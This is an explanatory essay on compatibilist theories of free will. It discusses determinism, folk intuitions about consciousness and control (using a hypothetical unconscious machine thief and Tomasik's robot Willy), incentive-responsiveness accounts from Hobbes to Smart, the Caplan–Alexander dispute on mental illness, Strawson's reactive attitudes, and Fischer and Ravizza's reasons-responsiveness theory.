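# Free Will, Control and Consciousness: Compatibilist Theories and What Ordinary People Judge By

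## The question and the terms it is asked in

Free will is the control over one's choices and actions that people usually think someone needs before praise or blame is fair. Most of the philosophy about it concerns whether anyone could have such control if earlier events settle everything that happens. There is also a dispute about the role of experience.

Imagine a machine that looks, talks and acts exactly like a person. It drives more slowly where there are speed cameras. But it feels nothing, neither pain when it says "ouch" nor pleasure when it gets paid. In a café, it sees a man leave without his wallet. The machine weighs the wallet's probable value against the chance of getting caught, and takes it. It would have left the wallet alone if there had been a guard at the door. Did it steal the wallet of its own free will?

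One can say yes because the machine, like any thief, had options, compared them, and would have acted differently at a higher price, but one can also say no because it had no conscious experience of the theft. Shepherd (2014), in *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility*, asked members of the public about a very similar case. We need to define some terms before we can interpret their answers.

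### Determinism and the positions on it

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines this fixing as logical entailment, meaning that a complete description of the world at one moment, together with the laws, entails every later state of the world. Nobody has settled whether our world is deterministic.

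Determinism is often confused with fatalism and predictability. Fatalism holds that certain events will happen no matter what anyone does, whereas in a deterministic world what people do helps bring about later events. Determinism also differs from predictability, because a chaotic system can follow deterministic laws exactly and still be impossible for any finite observer to forecast.

Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true, and incompatibilism denies this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) gives two main arguments for incompatibilism. The first is that if the past and the laws of nature allow only one future, nobody can ever do anything other than what they do. The second is that if conditions before a person's birth were already enough to produce her action, she is not its ultimate source.

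Older compatibilists held that "she could have done otherwise" just means that she would have done otherwise if she had wanted to, which can be true in a deterministic world. This analysis fails in some cases. Suppose Danielle has a psychological condition that makes her unable even to want to touch a blond dog. Her father, who doesn't know this, offers her a blond puppy and a black one, and she happily picks the black one. She would have picked up the blond puppy if she had wanted to, so on this analysis she could have done so. But she could not have picked it up, because her condition made her unable to want to. Some compatibilists looked for a better account of the ability to do otherwise, while others stopped requiring that ability and asked what sort of control a free action involves.

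Libertarians (the word has nothing to do with politics here) are incompatibilists who think that people have free will and therefore reject determinism. Free will sceptics think that nobody has it. Some sceptics argue from the truth of determinism. Others think that chance in the laws of physics would not give people free will, or that nobody could possibly meet the conditions for having it.

Nahmias (2012), in *Free will and responsibility*, points out that this list is incomplete. Someone could think determinism is no threat to free will and still doubt that humans have it, for instance because conscious thoughts turn out to cause nothing. The psychologist Daniel Wegner raises this doubt by claiming that the experience of willing is an inference and not a cause of action. The doubt is independent of determinism, since conscious thoughts could cause actions, or fail to, whether or not determinism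 is true.

Compatibilism is the majority view among professional philosophers. For *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) invited 7,685 philosophers to take the PhilPapers survey in autumn 2020, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. On free will, 59.2% accepted or leaned toward compatibilism, 18.8% libertarianism and 11.2% the view that there is no free will. The rest were undecided, held another view or objected to the question. The exact share could be off by a fair amount because the response rate was low, but compatibilism's lead is wide and has lasted. In PhilPapers' *Free will* results for comparable departments, its share was 59.1% in 2009 and 62.8% in 2020.

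The free will question offered no option about consciousness. Another question in the same survey, about philosophical zombies, is closer to the café example. These are creatures that match human beings in every physical or functional respect but have no experience, and about six in ten respondents thought them at least conceivable. The machine is easier to imagine than a zombie, because it has to match us only in behaviour and can have anything inside.

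### Why blame comes into it

Free will matters to most people because moral responsibility seems to depend on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002), the debate is mostly about responsibility in the sense that people deserve blame for doing wrong and praise for doing more than others could reasonably expect. Blame brings resentment, rebuke and sometimes worse, so it seems unfair to blame anyone for something that was not up to them. Free will is supposed to be the control that makes an action up to the person, and some philosophers even define it as the strongest kind of control that moral responsibility requires, whatever that turns out to be.

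Courts already use a rough concept of free will. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) gives the example that judges attribute a premeditated crime to the person's free will, but not harm that a sleepwalker causes by accident.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the relevant sense of "deserves" as basic desert, meaning that a person merits praise or blame for the act itself, regardless of its consequences. Fining the machine may well reduce wallet theft, and if that were the only purpose of blame, there would be little left to argue about. It is much harder to say whether a machine that cannot mind the fine could deserve it. A person's answer about the machine's free will may therefore depend on which sort of blame they have in mind, which is one reason researchers usually ask about free will and responsibility in separate questions.

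### Three things "conscious" can mean

The claim that the machine is not conscious is still ambiguous. A woman may drive home on a familiar road while going over a quarrel with her brother.

She feels the low sun in her eyes and the heat of her anger, so there is something it is like to be her at that moment. Philosophers call this experience phenomenal consciousness.

Then a child steps off the kerb. She brakes, tells her passenger what she saw, and decides to take the last mile slowly. The sight of the child is available to her for reasoning, for speech and for the control of what she does, and this availability is access consciousness. Plenty of what guides her driving seems to have less of it. She stopped at three red lights on the way and, if her passenger asks, cannot recall one of them. (Whether she experienced the lights and forgot them, or never experienced them at all, is a question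 her silence does not settle.)

Reflective consciousness is conscious thought about one's own options, motives or reasons, before or during an action. A driver thinking about a recent quarrel may reflect on whether she was unfair and whether to ring the other person tonight, without reflecting on her steering at all. That hardly makes the steering unfree. Nahmias notes that most theories of free will require people to be able to reflect consciously on their reasons at some relevant point, but do not require reflection to accompany every free act.

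The machine in the café lacks phenomenal consciousness by stipulation. It seems to have access consciousness, since it uses information about the wallet in its planning and could report that information afterwards. Whether it has reflective consciousness is less clear. It can rank its options and explain its motives, but if a thought has to be felt to be conscious, the machine has only something that works like reflection. Two people could therefore agree that free will requires consciousness and still disagree about whether the machine meets that requirement.

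### Two hypotheses and four thieves

Folk intuitions are the judgements that people without philosophical training make about cases like these. One hypothesis is that these judgements depend on behavioural control, meaning the capacities to choose, adjust and inhibit action, which can be described without mentioning experience. The simplest form of behavioural control is incentive-responsiveness. Behaviour is incentive-responsive if it would change when its expected rewards or penalties changed. The rival hypothesis is that folk intuitions depend on consciousness, and in particular phenomenal consciousness. Varying the two features independently gives four versions of the lost-wallet case.

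| | Conscious | Not conscious |
|---|---|---|
| Responsive to incentives | An ordinary thief, who would leave the wallet if a guard were watching. Control hypothesis: free. Consciousness hypothesis: free. | The machine, which would also leave it. Control hypothesis: free. Consciousness hypothesis: not free. |
| Not responsive to incentives | A thief with a compulsion, who feels and understands what he is doing but would do it with a policeman at his side. Control hypothesis: not free. Consciousness hypothesis: free. | A sleepwalker, who carries the wallet off and would do so in front of anybody. Control hypothesis: not free. Consciousness hypothesis: not free. |

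Only the cases of the machine and the compulsive thief can distinguish between the hypotheses. The hypotheses make the same predictions about the ordinary thief and the sleepwalker, so surveys about those two cases can't show which is right. This is a practical problem because nearly everyone we deal with in daily life has both control and experience, as the ordinary thief does, so nobody needs to know which of the two their judgements track.

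The prediction that people will call the compulsive thief free looks odd, and few philosophers would defend it. A more modest version of the consciousness hypothesis is that people require both control and experience for free will. It makes the same prediction as the control hypothesis about the compulsive thief and a different one only about the machine. So the compulsive thief tests whether people think consciousness is sufficient for free will, and the machine tests whether they think it is necessary.

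A company is another candidate for the top right cell, alongside machines of this kind. It changes its conduct when fines go up, and survey results described in Scientific American suggest that people will apply some psychological concepts to a corporation but are reluctant to say that it is experiencing great joy. But a company is made of conscious people, so the invented machine is a clearer example.

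### How a vignette study works

A vignette study is an experiment in which people read a short story and then rate statements about it. The researchers write versions of the story that differ in one feature, or in two that they vary separately, and usually assign each person one version at random.

The first study in *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, by Nahmias, Allen and Loveall, grouped readers by whether they thought that some humanlike robots had conscious experiences. Those who thought so also attributed more free will to the robots. But the groups may have differed in other ways; perhaps some people are generous in what they attribute to robots. For the second study, the researchers therefore assigned the descriptions at random, so that generous readers would be spread across the groups. They also excluded participants who failed attention checks or rushed through.

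One of Shepherd's experiments shows what happens to the ratings. Jim has a neurological condition: he has no conscious control over his left hand, which sometimes undoes the buttons his right hand has just done up. He loses $100 at darts, and punches the winner. In half the versions he does it with the right hand and in half with the left. Shepherd also varied Jim's character, making him either a proud brawler or a committed pacifist, in order to test theories on which free actions flow from a deep self, the lasting values and motives that an agent endorses. The 144 participants rated how far they agreed that Jim acted of his own free will, on a scale from 1 to 6. (The article's description of the scale has the ends reversed; its results make sense only if 6 means strong agreement.)

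The mean is the average rating in a group. For the right hand, the means were 5.80 for the brawler and 5.37 for the pacifist. For the left hand, they were 2.91 for the brawler and 2.14 for the pacifist. Ratings were about 3.1 points higher for the right hand than for the left when averaged over the two characters, and 0.6 points higher for the brawler than for the pacifist when averaged over the two hands.

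Both differences were statistically significant, meaning that gaps this large would rarely occur by chance if the feature made no difference. Significance is a poor guide to how much a feature matters, because even a trivial gap becomes significant with enough participants. An effect size measures how much the feature matters. Shepherd used partial eta squared, which is S / (S + E), where S is the variation in ratings associated with the feature and E is the variation among people who read the same version. It ranges from 0 to 1, and was 0.793 for the hand and 0.128 for character.

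The table shows that this result does not favour consciousness over behavioural control, despite the large effect size, because the two stories differ in both. Jim's left hand is outside his conscious control and also sometimes defies his wishes, so changing hands removes much of his behavioural control along with any conscious steering of the punch. Both hypotheses therefore predict lower ratings for the left hand, just as both predict that people will call the ordinary thief free and the sleepwalker not free. Shepherd concedes that some participants may have thought that the hand threw the punch and Jim did nothing.

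Researchers also want to know why a feature moves the ratings, and for that they often use mediation analysis. Here is an example with made-up numbers. Suppose that describing a machine as conscious raises its free will rating by 1 point, and someone suspects that this is because readers think a conscious machine makes real choices. The analysis goes in steps:

1. Confirm that the description raises free will ratings (by 1 point).
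2. Confirm that it raises agreement that the machine makes choices (say by 2 points).
3. Among people who read the same description, see how free will ratings rise with belief in choice (say by 0.4 for each point).
4. Multiply: 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. That much of the effect goes by way of choice, and 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 is left over.

If the description affected judgments of freedom only by changing whether readers believed the machine made choices, statisticians would call this full mediation. But the analysis can't establish which way the influence runs, because the descriptions were randomly assigned and the readers' beliefs were not. Some readers may have credited the machine with choosing because they had already judged it free.

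## Free will as responsiveness to incentives

If there had been a guard at the door, both the thief and the machine in the café would have left the wallet alone. Some compatibilists have thought that free will is little more than this responsiveness to incentives. On their account, an act is free in the sense that matters for responsibility if the agent would have acted differently had the expected reward or penalty been suitably different.

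The word "expected" distinguishes agents from things that are merely pushed about. Tomasik (2014), who defends a version of the account, points out that water running downhill also changes course when something blocks its path, and he thinks people differ from water in degree. But the water has to reach the barrier before it changes course, whereas the thief only has to see the guard, because he acts on what he thinks will happen.

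"Suitable" is harder to pin down. Suppose a driver wants to leave her van in a loading bay, which would save her a walk that she would pay 30 euros to avoid. If p is the chance of a fine and F is its size, she parks when

30 > p × F.

If a warden is certain to come (p = 1), she parks when the fine is 10 and drives on when it is 50. If a warden comes only half the time, a fine of 50 has an expected cost of 25, so she parks.

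Now suppose the fine is 10 and certain, and she parks. The fine did not deter her, but on this account she still parked freely, because she would have driven on if the fine had been 50. The account has to allow for this, because nearly everyone a court punishes was undeterred by the existing penalties. If freedom required being deterred by the penalty in force, hardly any of them would have acted freely.

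But another driver might leave the bay only for a fine of 5,000, and a third only if somebody threatened to shoot him. The definition sets no limit on how strong the necessary incentive can be before an act stops being free. One can treat freedom as a matter of degree or choose a cutoff.

The definition doesn't mention experience either. Tomasik describes a robot called Willy that calculates a score for each available action and performs the one with the highest score. Breaking a cookie jar scores 1.23, mostly for the noise, minus 12 for each expected scolding. One day, when its experimenter has left for the airport, Willy puts the expected number of scoldings at 0.01. Breaking the jar then scores 1.23 − 12 × 0.01 = 1.11, while feeding the bunny scores only 0.12, so Willy breaks the jar. With everything else fixed, it would have fed the bunny if the expected number of scoldings had been above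 about 0.09, since (1.23 − 0.12) / 12 ≈ 0.09. Tomasik doesn't ask whether Willy feels anything before concluding that it has a limited kind of free will.

### From Hobbes to Smart

In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes argued that a man is free when nothing stops him from doing what he wills. He thought the law could justly punish even an act the man was causally bound to perform, because punishment gives him and others a motive to obey in future. A century later, David Hume defined liberty as the power to act or not act as one wills, and said that everyone who is not "a prisoner and in chains" has it. He added that laws rely on rewards and punishments having regular effects on the mind.

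Moritz Schlick, a leading member of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers who wanted to rid philosophy of questions that no evidence could settle, turned these ideas into a theory of responsibility in *Problems of Ethics* (1930). As Bonicalzi (2024) explains in *Free Will: A Pseudo-Problem?*, Schlick traced the quarrel about determinism to an ambiguity in the word "law". The laws of a state compel people because the state threatens anyone who disobeys, whereas laws of nature only describe what happens. The laws of astronomy describe how the planets move without forcing them to move that way. Similarly, a psychological law describing how motives lead to choices does not force anyone to choose against her wishes. Schlick therefore took freedom to be the opposite of compulsion, not of causation.

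Schlick then argued that when people ask who is responsible for something, they want to know whom to punish. He thought revenge barbaric and regarded punishment as education, which gives the offender a motive not to repeat the act and others a motive not to copy it. On this view, the responsible person is "the one upon whom the motive must have acted". A great-grandfather may have passed on a vicious temper, but punishment can no longer influence him. When one man threatens another into a crime, blame goes to the man who made the threat, because society needs to change his conduct. Schlick thought people are reluctant to punish someone with a severe mental disorder because promises and threats would not change what that person does.

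Patrick Nowell-Smith argued in 1948 that we call a man guilty because punishing him would do some good, reversing the usual view that he is punishable because he is guilty. J. J. C. Smart, in "Free-Will, Praise and Blame" (1961), compared two reasons why a schoolboy might not do his homework. If the boy is lazy, threats and coaxing may get him to do it, but if he is too stupid, they make no difference. Smart thought this was why it makes sense to blame laziness and not stupidity. He also wanted people to drop the part of blame that implies a person could have done otherwise in some way independent of all causes. Without it, we can still grade a person's character as we grade apples, and try to improve it.

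Blame is only one kind of incentive, and an agent can respond to others without responding to it. Early in Tomasik's story, the experimenter has forgotten to give scolding any weight in Willy's calculations, so shouting at it changes nothing. Willy would still have stopped breaking jars if feeding the bunny had brought a larger reward. It is therefore already free by the general definition, but Smart would have had no reason to blame it.

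### The argument step by step

The reasoning that Schlick, Nowell-Smith and Smart share goes roughly like this:

1. We need to know whether people act freely in order to decide whom to praise, blame, reward and punish.
2. The purpose of praise, blame, reward and punishment is to influence conduct.
3. They can influence a piece of conduct only if it depends on the consequences that the agent expects.
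4. So the freedom we need to know about is this dependence on expected consequences.
5. Conduct can depend on expected consequences even if determinism is true.
6. So determinism is no threat to the freedom we need to know about.

The third premise is the reason for treating a theft and a seizure differently. A threat works on a thief because he hears it, believes it and weighs it against the money. If a man knocks over a vase during an epileptic seizure, no such step comes before the movement, and a fine of a million would not have prevented it. (The fine might have persuaded him to take his medicine that morning, and then it makes sense to hold him responsible for not taking it.)

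Whether an act was incentive-responsive is as real a fact in a deterministic world as in any other. In such a world, the same earlier events would always produce both the theft and the seizure. But we test for responsiveness by changing one of those events, and putting a guard in the room would prevent the theft but not the seizure.

Schlick went further and claimed that responsibility would be impossible without determinism, because incentives could not influence uncaused choices. This is too strong. If posting a guard cuts the chance of a theft from 60% to 5%, it is well worth doing, even if nothing determines what the thief will do. Bonicalzi notes that Karl Popper called Schlick's choice between determinism and pure chance absurd, and that many philosophers now accept that a cause can make its effect more probable without guaranteeing it.

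The first two premises are much easier to doubt. Campbell (1951), in *Is Free Will A Pseudo-Problem?*, granted that laws of nature do not compel anyone, but denied that incompatibilists had ever relied on the idea that they do. Incompatibilists worry that if determinism is true, nobody could have acted otherwise. Campbell also compared Schlick's theory with how people assign responsibility. We blame the dead, though we cannot punish them. We make allowances for an offender who had a terrible childhood, though he may be just as easy to influence as anyone else. And if a sincere but muddled man does harm, at great personal sacrifice, because he thinks it his duty, we might penalise him without thinking him wicked at all.

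Schlick could answer that a dead man's motives were once open to influence, and that this is enough to make him responsible. Campbell thought that someone who cared only about controlling future conduct could not give this answer. Bonicalzi finds this criticism unpersuasive, because Schlick was trying to identify the person in whom the causes of the act came together, whether or not anybody can punish that person now. This may resolve the problem of the dead, but it doesn't help with the man who had a terrible childhood, because the causes came together in him as surely as in anybody.

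### A policeman or a gun

Some legal systems excuse people who knew that an act was wrong but could not stop themselves, so courts have had to decide when an impulse counts as irresistible. An opinion in *United States v. Kunak*, an American military appeal, cites an army manual with three criteria for someone with a compulsive neurosis. The act had to belong to a recognisable neurotic pattern. The accused had to have felt mounting anxiety, or tension that the offence relieved. The compulsion also had to be so strong that he would have acted even with a policeman at his side, a criterion lawyers call the "policeman at the elbow" test.

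The test uses near-certain arrest as the suitable penalty, and it can misclassify both free and unfree actions. An assassin who wants a public trial may plan for months and then shoot in front of the police. He fails the test only because arrest is part of his plan. A kleptomaniac may pass it by waiting until the shop is empty, yet still be acting on a compulsion she has fought for years.

In practice, evaluators rarely rely on lack of control alone. Donohue, Arya and colleagues studied 416 defendants whom hospital evaluators had assessed as not criminally responsible. The evaluators based that assessment solely on an impaired ability to control conduct in only 44 cases (11%). Some of the evaluators did not adequately explain what evidence they had used.

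The economist Bryan Caplan draws the same distinction for mental illness rather than free will, using a gun in place of the policeman. Economists distinguish constraints, which limit what a person can do, from preferences, which rank the things he can do. *The Economics of Szasz* (Caplan 2006) argues that paralysis is a constraint, while most of what psychiatrists call mental illness consists of unusual preferences. For doubtful conditions, Caplan proposes the "Gun-to-the-Head Test". By this test, if a change of incentives is enough to change someone's behaviour, the person could have acted differently all along. If even a gun changes nothing, the person very probably could not have.

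This view relies on the old analysis of "could have done otherwise" and has the same trouble with Danielle, who cannot even want to touch a blond dog. A gun might terrify her into picking up the blond puppy, but that would not show that she could have picked it up when her father simply offered it to her. The gun may have given her a motive that she was otherwise unable to have.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2015) raises a different objection to the test in *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness*. He compares Alice, who has depression and attention problems, with Bob, who has flu. Both miss work, cannot concentrate, and spend the day in bed, so he asks why only Bob counts as constrained. Caplan replied in *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness* that flu changes both preferences and constraints, since when he is ill he feels less like lifting weights and also can't lift as much. Alexander (2020),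 in *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych*, answered that nobody who complains of flu is complaining that they can't lift as much. He gave the example of shingles, which once made him scratch himself constantly. Because he would have sat on his hands if someone had held a gun to his head, Caplan's test would treat his shingles as just a new preference for scratching.

Alexander suggests dividing preferences into goals, which a person is glad to have, and urges, which he would rather not have. He imagines a drinker whose goal of staying sober for his family has a strength of 100 and whose urge to drink has a strength of 200. A drug takes 20 off the urge and a circle of sober friends adds 20 to the goal, but the goal is still weaker, at 120 against 180. Therapy adds another 10, and a threat from his boss, a large sum staked on his sobriety and a book about self-control add 20 each. The goal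 is now stronger, at 190 against 180, and he stops drinking. Later a friend dies and he drops out of his support group, which leaves the goal at 170 and the urge at 200, and he relapses. A threat at gunpoint would add thousands to the goal, and he would stop drinking at once.

So the drinker responds to incentives at every step, and Alexander can accept this. He objects that the gun example shows only what the man would do if there were a gun, whereas in his actual life the urge is stronger. Caplan is not persuaded, because people often wish they had different preferences, and that does not make the preferences they have a disease.

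Alexander, in *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness*, also argues that preferences shade into constraints. A demon threatens to kill a runner who usually gives up after 5 kilometres unless he goes on. He manages 6, then 7. A still worse threat gets him to 7.1, and then he collapses. It seems arbitrary to say that he merely preferred not to run 7.1 kilometres but was unable to run 7.2, because going on became steadily harder until no threat was enough.

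The gun test separates drinking from paralysis, but it doesn't distinguish a man who would stop drinking for a fine of 50 from one who would stop only to save his life. Most people would want to know about that difference when assigning blame.

### Tics, vouchers, dogs and hold-ups

Tics are sudden, repeated movements or sounds, such as blinking or clearing the throat. In 2004 the psychologists Douglas Woods and Michael Himle tested whether four children with Tourette syndrome, a condition that causes persistent tics, could suppress them. In some sessions the children could tic freely, and in others the researchers told them to suppress their tics. In a third set of sessions, the researchers gave the same instruction and also rewarded the children with a token, worth a little money, for every ten seconds without a tic. Tics fell by about a tenth with the instruction alone and by about three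 quarters when the children also earned tokens.

Most of those tics were free by the definition we started with, since a few coins were enough to prevent them. Yet hardly anyone would blame a child for blinking. Many people with tics describe an urge that builds up until the tic relieves it, so holding back takes effort, and we can't tell from a few short sessions with four children what a child could keep up through a school day. A defender of the account might say that the child controls whether to hold a tic back for a while but not whether the urge comes. That seems right, but it means that a suitable incentive has to work without requiring more of the person than we could fairly ask. Deciding what is fair to ask is a moral judgement, which the definition was supposed to avoid.

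Caplan cites studies of contingency management, in which patients earn rewards for staying off drugs, as evidence that a high percentage of heavy users will quit "for a moderate price". In one of the best known, published in 1994, Stephen Higgins and colleagues randomly assigned 40 cocaine-dependent adults to counselling alone or counselling plus vouchers. During the first 12 weeks, each cocaine-free urine sample earned a voucher for goods in shops. The first voucher was worth $2.50, the value rose by $1.25 with each consecutive clean sample, and a positive sample reset it to $2.50. In the voucher group, 75% of patients completed the 24 weeks of treatment, compared with 40% in the other group. Patients' longest period of confirmed abstinence averaged 11.7 weeks with vouchers and 6.0 without.

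So cocaine use is clearly not like a seizure. But these patients had come for treatment, and a difference between averages does not show that each of them could have stopped in exchange for vouchers. Many people with an addiction have also kept using even when they risked losing a job or a marriage, which is worth far more than a few vouchers. The driver in the loading bay responds to the size of the expected loss. The patients seem to have responded to small rewards that were certain and came quickly, when much larger losses that were distant or uncertain had not been enough. If so, asking whether they were responsive to incentives is too simple, because they responded to some much more than to others.

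Dogs satisfy the definition easily. Campbell imagines one that runs off with the chops meant for its master's lunch. Punishing the dog may well improve its behaviour, yet we do not hold it morally responsible. He thinks this is because we assume the dog couldn't help it, whereas we credit people with a freedom that breaks the chain of causes. A simpler explanation is that a dog can learn that taking chops leads to trouble without any idea that the chops belong to somebody. Infants likewise repeat whatever brings a smile long before they understand what a promise is. Tomasik accepts that chickens and simple robots have a little free will. Philosophers who want a sharper division usually require the agent to respond to reasons, including moral ones, and not just to rewards.

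People under threat are the most awkward case for this view because they respond fully to incentives. Suppose a bank cashier hands over money only because a robber points a pistol at her. Caplan holds that if a gun changes what a drinker does, this proves that the drinker was able to choose. By the same test the cashier was able to choose, yet the gun is our reason for saying that she was not free. Schlick would blame the robber, since his behaviour is what needs changing. That is good advice about whom to punish, but it doesn't identify anything missing in the cashier's control over what she did. It may be better to say that she had control, used it sensibly, and deserves no blame because handing over the money was the right thing to do. If so, responsiveness to incentives is at most part of what we look for before blaming someone, since we also consider whether the person did anything wrong.

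### Managing people and resenting them

In his lecture "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), P. F. Strawson agreed with Schlick and Smart that determinism is no threat to responsibility, but he objected to the way they defended responsibility, which was to justify blame and punishment as useful means of regulating behaviour. Anyone who worries about determinism will feel that this leaves out whether the person deserves to be blamed or punished, and Strawson thought they were right.

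Strawson looked for the missing part in ordinary relationships. Suppose a man steps on a woman's hand. It may hurt as much if he was trying to help her as if he did it out of contempt, but she will resent only the contempt. Strawson called resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings reactive attitudes, which are responses to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show us. We also have matching attitudes on behalf of others, such as indignation, and towards ourselves, such as guilt.

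We can suspend these attitudes and see someone as a person to manage, treat or train. Strawson called this the objective attitude. We take it towards very young children and people with severe mental disorders, and sometimes towards a difficult relative when we need a rest from quarrelling. He doubted that anyone could take it towards everybody all the time, and he did not think determinism gives us a reason to try. We drop resentment when we learn that the man did not mean to step on the hand, or that he is not capable of ordinary adult relationships. Determinism does not imply that nobody ever means what they do, or that everyone is incapable of such relationships.

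Schlick's theory describes blame entirely from the objective attitude. It has particular trouble explaining unexpressed blame, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* calls more familiar than private praise. A daughter may silently resent her dead father without trying to improve his conduct or anyone else's. Gratitude raises a similar problem, because when a stranger runs after you to return your wallet, you do not thank him in order to influence his future behavior.

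Tomasik offers an evolutionary reply. Revenge leaves the avenger worse off and doesn't undo the wrong, so a creature that only calculated would not retaliate, and others would learn that they could wrong it safely. If a creature feels that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, its threat of revenge is credible. The sense of desert may therefore exist because of its effects on incentives, even though nobody who feels it is thinking about incentives. This could well be true, but it explains why we resent people, not whether they deserve it. Tomasik thinks that the feeling is now often harmful and that kindness usually works better.

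Smart's successors have tried to include the reactive attitudes in a forward-looking theory. Victoria McGeer argues that resentment is one way people influence each other. A resentful person demands an answer from the wrongdoer, and people become better at noticing moral reasons by learning to answer such demands. On this view, resenting someone is quite different from training a dog, because it involves treating him as capable of understanding a complaint.

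Manuel Vargas, in *Building Better Beings* (2013), distinguishes justifying the practice of blame from deciding whether to blame a particular person. He argues that the practice is worth having because over time it makes people better at recognising moral considerations and acting on them. Within the practice, whether someone deserves blame depends on what she did, the will she showed, and whether she could recognise and act on the moral considerations at the time, not on whether blaming her will do any good. Similarly, football has a penalty rule to discourage fouls, but the referee awards a penalty for the foul just committed, whether or not it will improve that player's behaviour.

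This view explains why we can blame the dead father and the offender whom nothing will reform, but not the dog. It does not establish basic desert. Vargas answers that our ordinary idea of responsibility may require something that doesn't exist, and that we should revise the idea. But if blame depends on the will that someone showed, the machine in the café is harder to judge than it was for Schlick, who needed to know only that a fine would work. Resenting the machine makes sense only if it can show contempt or indifference towards the man whose wallet it took, and it is not obvious that something without feelings can.

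## Free will as responsiveness to reasons

A reason is any consideration that counts for or against doing something. A guard at the café door gives the thief a reason to leave the wallet alone. The fact that the wallet belongs to someone else is also a reason, and it would still be one if the guard went home. Incentives are reasons that concern what the agent stands to gain or lose. Other reasons are moral, or concern someone else's interests; for example, the owner may need the money for his rent.

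People can also understand a reason, which takes more than reacting to it. Campbell's dog could learn to leave the chops alone, but a child who learns that the chops were somebody's dinner can work out that the same reason applies to a neighbour's sandwich or a borrowed bicycle, and can explain this to her brother. Reasons-responsiveness is the capacity to recognise reasons, including moral ones, and to act on them. Some compatibilists think this capacity is the control that free will consists in.

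John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed the best-known reasons-responsiveness theory in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers regard it as the gold standard for contemporary compatibilism. The theory is compatibilist about responsibility in particular. Fischer thinks people could be morally responsible in a deterministic world even if determinism meant they could never do otherwise.

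### Control without alternatives

In one of Fischer and Ravizza's examples, Sally is having a driving lesson in a car with two sets of controls. She turns right, and the instructor lets her. If she had tried to turn left, he would have used his own controls to turn the car right anyway. Sally steered the car, although she could not have made it go anywhere else. Fischer and Ravizza say she had guidance control of the car but not regulative control, which would also include the power to make it go another way.

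Sally could at least have tried to turn left. Harry Frankfurt described a case without even that option in "Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility" (1969). A man called Black wants Jones to do something, say burn down a barn, but prefers not to intervene unless he has to. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If he sees that Jones is going to decide against it, he will make Jones decide to burn the barn, perhaps by tampering with his brain. But Jones decides to burn it for his own reasons, and Black does nothing. Jones could not have decided otherwise, yet he seems just as blameworthy as if Black had never existed.

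Critics such as David Widerker asked how Black knows what Jones is going to decide. If some earlier sign guarantees the decision, the story assumes determinism, and an incompatibilist will deny that Jones is responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee it, Jones could still have decided otherwise. Alfred Mele and David Robb replied in 1998 with a case that needs no sign, in which a process in the agent's brain will produce the decision at a certain moment unless he makes the same decision on his own at that moment. He does make it on his own.

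Widerker also challenged anyone who blames Jones to say what Jones should have done instead. Fischer (2006), in *A Reply to Pereboom, Zimmerman and Smith*, answers that we should judge Jones by whether he met the relevant standards of conduct, not by whether he had an alternative. This will not satisfy someone who thinks it unfair to hold people to standards they could not have met. But Frankfurt's case still makes it reasonable to look for control in how an action actually came about.

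That creates a difficulty for anyone who explains control as responsiveness to reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with Frank Zappa playing the banjo. Zappa seems responsive to reasons because he would switch to his guitar if Jimi Hendrix walked in and asked him to. The example then adds Jerry Garcia, a benevolent demon who will manipulate Zappa if he shows any sign of stopping. Zappa would now keep playing the banjo whatever Hendrix asked, so he no longer seems responsive, although Garcia has not done anything.

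Fischer's solution is to consider only the process in Zappa that actually led him to play, which Fischer calls the mechanism. We imagine that Garcia is absent and Hendrix makes his request, and ask what the same mechanism would produce. Zappa would pick up the guitar, so the mechanism is responsive to reasons. If Garcia had intervened, the banjo playing would have come from a different mechanism.

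### Recognising reasons and acting on them

As Todd and Tognazzini (2008) explain in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, an agent has guidance control of an action if and only if the action comes from the agent's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. Responsiveness consists of receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the capacity to turn recognised reasons into choices and actions.

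"Moderately" is defined in terms of all the possible situations in which the same kind of mechanism operates and the agent has sufficient reason to do something else.

- A mechanism is strongly responsive if the agent would recognise the reason and act on it in every one of these situations.
- It is weakly responsive if the agent would do so in at least one.
- It is moderately responsive if the agent would recognise such reasons, some of them moral, in an understandable pattern of situations, and would act on such a reason in at least one.

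Requiring strong responsiveness is too demanding because nobody could then be responsible for knowingly doing wrong, since anyone who does so is ignoring a sufficient reason. Weak responsiveness is not enough, as Fischer and Ravizza show with an example about the price of a ticket. In Todd and Tognazzini's version, a concertgoer pays $50 and would recognise that $5 million was too much, but not that $6 million was. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, describe Eric, who sees a price of $1,000 as a reason not to buy a Super Bowl ticket, but not a price of $1,001 or $5,000.

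We can compare Eric with two invented fans, Ana and Ben. All three buy a ticket for $50, and any price of $400 or more would be a sufficient reason for each of them to stay at home.

| Price | Ana | Eric | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | Sees that it is too much, buys anyway | Does not see it, buys | Sees it, buys anyway |
| $1,000 | Sees it, stays at home | Sees it, stays at home | Sees it, buys anyway |
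| $1,001 | Sees it, stays at home | Does not see it, buys | Sees it, buys anyway |
| $5,000 | Sees it, stays at home | Does not see it, buys | Sees it, buys anyway |

None of them is strongly responsive. Ana and Eric are both weakly responsive, because each would stay at home at $1,000. But anyone who understands why $1,000 is too much to pay will see that $1,001 is too much as well, so Eric has not understood the reason he reacts to. Ben understands it perfectly, but if he would ignore every other reason too, he cannot act on it. Only Ana can be moderately responsive, and only if she also recognises some moral reasons, such as having promised the money to a friend.

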